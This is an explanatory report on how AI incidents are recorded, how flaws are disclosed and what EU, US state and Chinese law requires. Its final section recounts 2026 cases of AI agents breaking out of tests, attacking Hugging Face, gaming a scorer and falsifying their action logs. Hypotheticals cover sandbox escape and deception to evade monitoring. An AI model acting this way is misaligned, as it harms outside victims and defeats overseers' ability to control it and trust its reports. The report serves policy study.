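Journalists sometimes cite as research an analysis based on their own reporting. Early in 2026 a blog post by Atherton said that fraud using deepfakes (convincing AI-made imitations of real people) had become "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later a *Guardian* headline credited a "study" with finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. McGregor lists the *Guardian*'s use of the analysis among the database's achievements, but Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, treat the episode as a warning about how much weight the public gives to informal statements.

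The same caution applies to trends. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if journalists write more about AI every year. Neither figure shows whether a given use of AI has become more dangerous.

Even a perfect list of incidents would not show how many people were harmed, because one entry can represent a single person or thousands. The *Pragmatic classification framework* searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2025 records represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations, because some summarised many cases, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

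### Why taxonomies can coexist and definitions clash

A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting incidents. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* offers several side by side, which causes little trouble because they answer different questions. For the child who fell ill after the pharmacy's chatbot told a father the wrong dose, an editor using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy would record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, and mark each label as known or only potential. Using a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, the editor would classify the illness as tangible harm to health that has already occurred. Using one of MIT's taxonomies, the editor would also record that an AI system caused the harm, unintentionally, after deployment.

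The main drawback of these taxonomies is the labour of applying them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that only 214 incidents then had CSET labels. Language models can label incidents much faster, and Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) describes a prototype built for this purpose, which became MIT's tracker. Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

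Definitions cause more trouble because they determine which events get recorded at all. An analyst can relabel an old record only if an editor accepted it in the first place. A legal definition can also determine whether a company has to report an event. The table shows how four definitions compared by Sidhu and colleagues apply to three invented events.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | California: "critical safety incident" |
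|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child becomes seriously ill after a parent follows a chatbot's wrong dose | Incident | Incident | Yes | No |
| The parent pours that dose, checks the label and throws it away | Incident, as near harm | Hazard | No | No |
| Outside any test, a frontier model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which makes a catastrophe materially more likely but has harmed nobody yet | Usually an "issue", unless harm nearly followed | Hazard | No | Yes |

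Small details change an event's classification. If the parent had never poured the medicine, nobody would have relied on the wrong answer, and the AI Incident Database would probably treat it as an issue, its term for a problem that has not yet led to a harmful event. The definitions are also hard for software to apply. In December 2026 the OECD's monitor listed a romance scam in Taiwan, in which a fraudster sent AI-generated pictures to an 81-year-old man. Bank staff and the police stepped in before he lost any money. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, but the language model labelled the case an incident even though its own output stated that someone had averted the harm.

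A shared channel could work even if governments never agree on one definition. It could accept all these events and record the facts that the definitions depend on, such as whether anyone was harmed, how serious the harm was and what prevented worse harm. Each database or authority could then select the reports that meet its own definition.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

The overlap between two databases can give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch and see what share of it is marked.

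Take two databases, with invented figures throughout. Database A holds 300 incidents and database B holds 200, with 60 in common. A therefore contains 60 of B's 200 incidents, or 30%. If B is a fair sample of all incidents, A should contain about 30% of those as well, and 300 is 30% of 1,000:

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

Together the databases hold 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so the estimate implies that about 560 went unrecorded.

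This only works if the analyst can tell when two entries describe the same event. If the databases share no identifiers and the analyst recognises only 30 of the 60 matches, the estimate doubles to 2,000, although the number of real incidents has not changed.

Incidents are difficult to match across existing databases. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that the databases differ considerably in structure and level of detail. They also differ in what they count as a separate event. Editors at the AI Incident Database add a lawsuit to the record of the original event, even a year later. The OECD's software collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that the software may treat later articles as a new event. Conflicting definitions reduce the matches further, because an event that qualifies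 for only one database has no matching record in the others.

Relying on the same newspapers biases the estimate in the other direction. The method assumes that an incident in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. Suppose that 2,000 incidents happened, newspapers covered 500 of them, and both databases drew at random from those 500. A's 300 incidents would be 60% of the covered ones, so A would contain about 120 of B's 200. The calculation would then give 300 × 200 / 120 = 500, which is only the number of incidents the newspapers covered and leaves out the other 1,500.

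Both errors can occur at once, and an analyst may not know which is larger. Comparing MIT's tracker with the AI Incident Database would be useless because every incident in one comes from the other, so the estimated number of missing incidents would be zero.

A better comparison would use a list that does not depend on journalists, such as complaints from users or records from hospitals. The OECD plans to add court rulings, decisions by regulators and reports from the public to its monitor. Researchers could compare the press reports with these other sources only if the OECD labels each entry with its source.

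### One report, many recipients

Collecting reports directly from the people who find problems would reduce dependence on the press. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, some belonging to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and others to security organisations and public databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers, child-safety groups and the people who run incident databases. They identified five problems that explain why direct reporting rarely works, and designed a form to address each one.

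| Problem | What they found | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a channel | Many researchers who find AI flaws did not know the existing options, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic | Lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| Knowing what it accepts | Google's security programme took only three of its four categories of prompt attack | Accepts every kind of flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident |
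| Giving useful details | Forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most asked for little about the system beyond the model's name | Requires 6 fields and offers up to 30 |
| Passing reports on | Little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors | Sends one report to several recipients |
| Handling illegal material | Few systems gave guidance on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which can be illegal even to possess | Stops the report and directs the user to the right authorities |

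Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a route to public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. People who receive reports said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only two of the forms included that question.

Experts who report flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. A developer may need to know which version of a model failed, in which mode, and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues compromised by showing each person filling in the form only the questions that fit their case.

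Suppose the sick child's mother fills in the form. It starts with three yes-or-no questions. She answers that the flaw has already caused harm, that she doesn't think someone with bad intentions could use it, and that it doesn't involve child sexual abuse material. The first two answers mark her report as an incident, so she skips the questions about attackers. If she had said that the flaw had harmed nobody but that someone with bad intentions could use it, the form would have treated it as a vulnerability.

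Next she identifies the system, and can leave out her contact details. She selects physical harm, then a more specific type. She rates the severity for her child separately from the severity for society. Academic researchers requested this distinction because some flaws do little harm to each person but a lot in total. She describes what happened, attaches a screenshot and explains what it shows. The form also shows company policies that the chatbot may have violated, based on the system she chose.

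The program saves her answers as a JSON-LD file, a format that labels each piece of information so that a recipient's software can tell the name of the model from the name of the harm without anyone retyping anything. The file also links the model to its developer. Other tools can convert the file into the formats that different organisations use.

Finally, the program suggests recipients. For her report, these would probably include the model's developer and an incident database. A security flaw would instead go to a body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps software companies fix vulnerabilities. She chooses among the suggestions, and the program sends the report through a direct connection or by email. She can also download the file and send it herself.

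The mother knows the pharmacy's name but probably not which model runs its chatbot. She can select "unknown" and still finish the form, but the program uses the model's name to identify the developer, so her report might never reach the company best able to fix the flaw. The possible recipients are mainly AI developers, security bodies and databases, so she might also have to contact the pharmacy separately. FLARE-AI therefore only partly helps people who cannot name the system that harmed them. For their reports to reach the developer, companies would have to disclose whose models they use, or whoever receives the report would have to find out.

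Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. They ran into ambiguous terms, missing "unknown" options and file uploads with no space for an explanation, and the team fixed these. The tests did not measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to later research. The testers were also specialists, and most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe, so the tests provide little evidence of how the mother would manage.

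When the study appeared in 2026, FLARE-AI was available as a demonstration, and several organisations had promised to connect their systems to it. The study gives no figures on real reports sent or flaws fixed through it. The study shows that one form can in principle serve many recipients, and that people at several large developers were willing to help design it. It is still unclear whether they will act on the reports they receive.

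### Flaws that affect several models at once

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of a 2025 paper, Longpre and Appel use the term "transferable flaws" for flaws that similar models share. For example, a prompt that gets one chatbot to give forbidden instructions may also work on others.

Suppose a researcher finds such a prompt and tells only one developer, which fixes its model and announces the fix. Attackers now know what to try on the other models. If the researcher publishes the prompt immediately, attackers learn of it at the same time as all the developers. If she tells no one, someone else may still find it.

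Longpre and Appel propose that she send a standard report to a Disclosure Coordination Center. In it, she would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. Frequency matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one alarming reply might be rare. The centre would pass the report to everyone who might have to act, including developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. It would also set a date for telling the public and consider requests for more time.

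A company that asks for six more months before a flaw is disclosed may have a difficult repair to make, or it may not want its customers to find out. Longpre and Appel leave the length of the delay to the centre. The centre would hold a collection of unrepaired flaws that would be valuable to an attacker, so whoever runs it would have to be trusted. Longpre and Appel also want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, a form of safe harbour.

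Computer security has worked this way for about three decades. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure by outsiders has improved security and made companies release repairs much sooner. But while an ordinary program either has a particular flaw or does not, an AI model may misbehave in 2% of conversations. Companies also change hosted models without telling users, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce a flaw found days earlier. Longpre and colleagues count only two entries related to machine learning in CVE, the common catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

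A trial at DEF CON 32, a hackers' conference, addressed how to decide what counts as a flaw. Participants received documents describing what a model was supposed to do and had to submit statistical evidence that it did something else. An independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues regard the event as proof that outsiders can do structured testing at scale. But the trial had a defined model, fixed rules and judges on hand, whereas a permanent centre would have to handle reports on dozens of changing models, often from people who disagree about what the models should do.

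### Patterns in many people's reports

Coordinated disclosure suits people who can demonstrate a flaw, but many people harmed by AI have only a single bad experience, which proves little. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports of such experiences with one system over time and looking for patterns.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it now flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. Online complaints exposed the problem because it was widespread and produced entertaining screenshots. If a chatbot gave slightly worse advice to people who write in Somali, complaints about it would be unlikely to go viral.

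Dai and colleagues propose that people affected by a specific system report problems with it to an administrator, which could be the company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside group. The administrator combines the reports to see how the system behaves. It then acts when the pattern meets certain conditions, since otherwise the scheme would do little more than collect feedback.

The closest existing model is the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Doctors and patients can report a problem without proving that the vaccine caused it. Officials compare the number of reports with how often the problem would be expected anyway, and investigate if there are too many, as there were for heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination.

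The same approach could work for software that writes up notes from medical appointments, one of Dai and colleagues' examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of a hospital's appointments concern pregnancy but 40% of the reported errors do. A doctor who saw one bad note would probably have corrected it and moved on, but the combined reports suggest that the software handles pregnancy badly. The hospital could warn its maternity staff and ask the supplier to investigate.

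The pattern could also arise because midwives are more likely than surgeons to report errors. Before blaming the software, the hospital should check a random sample of notes from both departments. Aggregated reports are good at showing where to look, but they have a similar problem to press reports, because some people are much more likely to complain than others. Activists or a competitor could also flood an open system with complaints.

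People cannot report an AI incident if they do not know that AI was involved. Dai and colleagues imagine an activist organisation that collects reports from people whose loan applications a bank rejected. Each rejection might look reasonable, but together the reports could show that the bank rejects Black applicants with sound finances more often than similar white applicants. The organisation would first have to find the applicants, and the applicants would have to suspect that something was wrong.

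It is hard to find patterns in a system's errors using incident databases, because their records usually describe news events involving many different systems. For example, the AI Incident Database has a record of the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. It describes what the police did, but not how often the software misidentified people or whom it misidentified most often. FLARE-AI leaves any search for patterns to the recipients of reports, because it stores none itself. This protects the people who send reports and gives attackers less to steal.

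In 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Companies already have much of the information it would need in complaints, bug reports and similar records. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" because they serve some of the purposes of incident reports without describing anything as a harm. Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from going further, and McGregor cites a March 2026 case in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction. Unless a company shares its complaints voluntarily or the law requires it to, an outside administrator has to rely on people who are willing to complain to the company and then again to the administrator.

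## What must developers report by law, and to whom?

Most companies that build or use AI have no AI-specific legal duty to report the harm it does. In early December 2026, the main exceptions are the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report under EU law, and a few frontier developers, who must report under California law. Reporting duties will begin in New York and Illinois in 2027. The EU also has a reporting duty for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but has postponed the rules it depends on. Reports go to officials, and in California and New York the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary. No rule requires the EU to publish anything.

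| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Probably from December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who must report | Companies that provide or use the system | The model's provider | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California |
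| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | National authorities | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California |
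| Near misses | No | Not under the Act's definition | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California |
| Public access | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
| Penalty | Set by each member state | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

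### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats sensitive uses of AI separately from powerful models. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models that other companies build products on.

Both duties apply to a "serious incident". Under the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is fairly broad because it includes indirect harm, and a breach of rights can count even if nobody is physically hurt. Near misses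 don't count because the harm must have happened.

Under Article 73, a company has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report everything else. Disruptions such as power cuts have the shortest deadline, perhaps because the authorities can still limit their effects.

The start date of Article 73, which covers incidents, is less clear, but in practice the article probably binds nobody yet. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, so lawyers could argue about its date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and a company could hardly owe a report on one before the high-risk rules apply.

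Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Act requires them to report without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The 5-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

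Both kinds of provider must also monitor their products after release. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how providers should analyse the data they collect. Two companies could both comply but produce figures that can't be compared.

The same paper notes that the two kinds of report go to different parts of the EU system, and that no rule requires anyone to combine them. Suppose a hiring company builds software on a large developer's model and the software discriminates. Once both duties apply, the hiring company might report to a national authority and the developer to the AI Office, which could leave each office with only part of the explanation.

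### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Lawmakers wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and that smaller companies' models might eventually need further legislation.

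A threshold based on computing power is easy to state but only a rough guide to danger. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, the law will not cover some of the most capable models. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

Developers must report four kinds of event, which the law calls critical safety incidents:

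- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

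The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

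These thresholds are high. On the most natural reading, an autonomous cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage and injured nobody would not count as a catastrophe. If thieves stole the weights of a leading model, one of the standard frontier risks, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until somebody was hurt. The law uses a broader definition for protecting whistleblowers than for the developer's duty to report. As FindLaw reproduces it, the broader definition covers models below the computing threshold and thefts of weights that cause only property damage.

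Only the deception clause covers events that have harmed nobody, so it is the closest thing in the law to a rule on near misses. It also requires the most judgement, because the developer has to decide whether the model was deceptive, whether the test was meant to provoke the behaviour, and whether catastrophe has become materially more likely. If the developer decides that any of these answers rules out a report, the state may never learn that there was a case to consider.

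The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, according to the text of the reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

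California's law requires only four items on the reporting form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved a model in use inside the company. It doesn't require the model's name, the cause or what the developer has done to prevent a repeat. The shortest of the forms that Longpre and colleagues compared for FLARE-AI had seven fields. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but doesn't have to. The office could design a fuller form, and whether it does may matter more than the deadline.

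Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a problem before it becomes an incident, but the developer writes them and decides what to emphasise.

The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The office will instead give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with companies' identities removed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. With so few developers and such high thresholds, there may be very little to summarise. If the office has reviewed only one or two incidents, it will also struggle to describe them usefully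 without identifying the companies.

The reporting duty covers more companies than the penalty for breaking it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that fails to report. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still report, though it doesn't face this penalty.

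*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the best case for starting this way. It argues that governments have too little evidence about AI risks to write good detailed rules but cannot safely wait for more. On this view, the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, while companies design their own precautions and officials check their claims. The report also says California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This understates a serious problem, because the law will fail in its main purpose if most of the informative events fall below its thresholds. The contributors know the law well, though some have since joined organisations with a stake in it, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

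### New York and Illinois

New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident but set a shorter reporting deadline. An earlier version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sidhu and colleagues recount. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's four kinds of critical safety incident and California's computing threshold.

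Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The period begins when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an internal inquiry open. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

From January 2027, a developer with a reportable incident will have to notify a disaster agency in California within fifteen days and a financial regulator in New York within three. Both states ask for the same four pieces of information, so one form could serve both.

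In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives its name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The office opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

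Chip Dispatch also describes the law as covering companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That is the threshold for a large frontier developer, but the section on incidents refers to any "frontier developer", so its wording includes smaller companies that have trained a big enough model.

New York also exempts the reports from public-records requests. Its yearly summary begins in 2028 and must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. This could be useful, because the people reading the reports will be the first to notice if they are getting too few reports or the wrong kind.

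The office may share reports with other government bodies, and the shared reports remain exempt from public-records requests. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would give states without an AI law some of the benefits of New York's, but they would receive reports only on the few events that meet the New York law's definition.

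Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027. *Trust but Verify* describes both it and New York's law as frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. Related laws are easier for a developer to deal with than unrelated ones, but these two also share the gaps in California's law.

### US federal law and China

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older rules that sometimes apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak, and federal rules add duties in fields such as healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law,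 can act against a company that misleads people about its product's safety.

All these rules apply only when some other damage occurs, such as a loss to investors or a leak of personal data. A developer that finds during testing that a model tries to evade human oversight may have no clear duty to tell anyone if nothing else has gone wrong. A bill in Congress would require companies to report such behaviour. Another proposal would let the secretary of commerce demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions. The federal practices published in October 2026 remain voluntary.

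State law could make federal guidance binding. California and New York both allow their offices to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules, provided its requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version. If it doesn't, it breaks state law, even if the federal government had only made a recommendation. New York also requires the developer to send the state copies of its reports to federal authorities, but California's text doesn't. Without copies, a state that accepted the federal substitute might not learn about the incidents.

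China regulates AI through a series of targeted rules. The World Internet Conference lists measures on generative AI services, the labelling of AI-made content, systems that imitate human interaction, and agents. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty applies only to illegal content, which in China includes political speech that the government prohibits. A model could give harmful medical advice without producing banned content, and the provider would then have no duty to report it under these measures. Separate cybersecurity rules require companies that run networks to report serious incidents within hours, whether or not AI was involved.

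*A pragmatic classification framework* stated that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York mandated AI-specific incident reporting. This seems right for reports of harm in general, but China would also belong on the list if its duty to report illegal output counts.

### Three tests of the triggers

Whether an incident must be reported depends first on the developer and the size of the disaster under the state laws, and on what the system is used for under Article 73. Three hypothetical events show how much falls outside both.

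Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants and marks down people with foreign-sounding names, and hundreds of them lose the chance of an interview. Hiring is a high-risk use and discrimination can breach fundamental rights, so once the duty applies, Article 73 would give the company 15 days to tell a national authority. But the company would first have to discover the pattern, and if it never compares how its software treats different groups, it could go years without knowing it has something to report. In California or New York, the frontier laws would not require a report even if the company knew about the pattern. Nobody has died, and the software may have used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Applicants could still sue for discrimination, but they would have to find the evidence themselves.

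In the second case, a man talks to a chatbot about suicide for several weeks. It discourages him from seeking help, and he kills himself. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 would probably not apply. If the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider might have to report to the AI Office, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system indirectly leads to. The provider could argue that the conversations did not cause the death, and causation is often difficult to establish. If the chatbot runs on a smaller model, neither EU duty is likely to apply.

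The California and New York definitions fit this death badly. They include loss of control of a frontier model that causes a death, but SB 53 does not define "loss of control". A chatbot that keeps talking to a user on the company's own website, as its training has led it to, is not out of control in the usual sense. A court might disagree, but until one does, lawyers would probably advise a developer that it has no duty to file.

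In the third case, a developer is testing how well an agent repairs software. The agent finds a weakness in its sealed test environment, reaches the internet and copies files from another company's server. Nobody is injured. Three of California's four categories require death, injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, so only the deception clause could apply, even though most people would expect a law on frontier risks to cover this incident. If the agent only used a software bug, the developer could say that it deceived nobody. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agent also falsified its activity log so that staff would not notice. Even then, the developer would have to conclude that catastrophe had become materially more likely.

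Whether an incident must be reported can also depend on the purpose of the test. A software-repair test is not designed to provoke deception, so the exemption for evaluations would not apply. If the developer had been testing whether the agent would deceive its overseers, the same falsified log could have been exempt, even though the agent would still have copied real files. Developers should not have to file a report every time a safety test finds something, so the exemption makes sense for behaviour that stays inside a test, but it makes less sense once the agent has reached somebody else's computer.

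In the EU, the escape would be a serious incident under the Act's definition only if it seriously harmed property or breached someone's rights, for example by exposing personal data. A developer that had signed the Code of Practice might still have to report it within five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach.

The company that lost the files could have a clearer duty to report the theft than the developer whose agent took them. If the files contained certain personal information, US state laws could require the company to notify the people whose information was taken. If its shares trade publicly and the theft mattered to investors, it would also have to disclose the breach. It might do both without knowing that an AI agent was responsible.

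Much of what is in the public incident databases falls outside these laws too. When a criminal clones a voice to cheat a pensioner, the company that made the voice software often has no duty to report it. The tests also show that the laws do not always leave out present harms. As written, EU law deals more clearly with the hiring software than California law does with the escaped agent.

### How 24 countries compare

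In the World Internet Conference's assessment, about a quarter of countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, one of the lowest shares among its 22 indicators. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

The assessment grades each country from S (best) to D and counts S and A as stable. To get an A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report AI incidents, and published official evidence that it has received or handled a specific incident since 2024. A country with only a channel, only a duty or only an arrangement for sharing information gets a B.

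A quarter of the 24 countries is about six. The assessors counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, and allowed state laws to count for the United States. Even if all four earned an A or better, about two other countries would also need a legal duty to report AI incidents to reach six. This seems to conflict with the finding that no other jurisdiction had such a duty in May 2026. However, the assessment's cut-off was three months later, and its criteria accept any formal rule that explicitly covers AI, so the two sources may be counting different things.

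The grades also depend on what governments publish, so they are better evidence of what governments can show than of how well their systems work. California and New York keep individual reports confidential, and a regulator that handled many incidents well without announcing any could score below one that publicised a single case.

They are weaker still on near misses, despite the indicator's name. An A does not require a country to cover near misses. An S, the highest grade, requires a formal way to share incident information and either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database, so a country could earn it without asking companies about near misses.

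## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about reporting?

In 2026, news of misbehaving AI agents was delayed at a different stage in almost every case. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police. OpenAI knew that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta cite the Australian and Gemini cases as evidence of a gap in regulation. A reporting deadline would have helped in Australia, but it couldn't have made Anthropic notice the false tip sooner.

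### Who reported the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly on 11 and 12 July. Each was supposed to be working alone on a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

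The first public report came from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems but did not name OpenAI. Five days later the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that the attack had come from OpenAI, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Until then, other companies could not tell from the announcement whether to prepare for a criminal gang or an AI test that had gone wrong.

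GovAI notes that California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, though they say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

The toughest official response therefore followed a report that OpenAI may not have been legally required to make. The response is good for accountability because someone with legal powers is now asking questions, but it could also discourage other companies from reporting incidents when the law is ambiguous.

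### What METR could investigate

OpenAI brought in METR while its own inquiry was still under way. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. They raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them, and later pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, so they spent six days there in total.

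Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

The investigation changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI's account, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised it in July, was that agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. This matters for prevention because a developer that believed the first explanation might lock away the answers and consider the problem solved.

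METR also found that the agents looked for ways to alter the logs of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, they falsified some entries, but only on a small scale. Even an honest company could therefore file a wrong report if it relied on an agent's own log.

OpenAI controlled much of what METR could examine and publish. METR focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process or its planned repairs. As a result, METR explained in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's staff noticed and reported the attack quickly enough. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check the claims in it.

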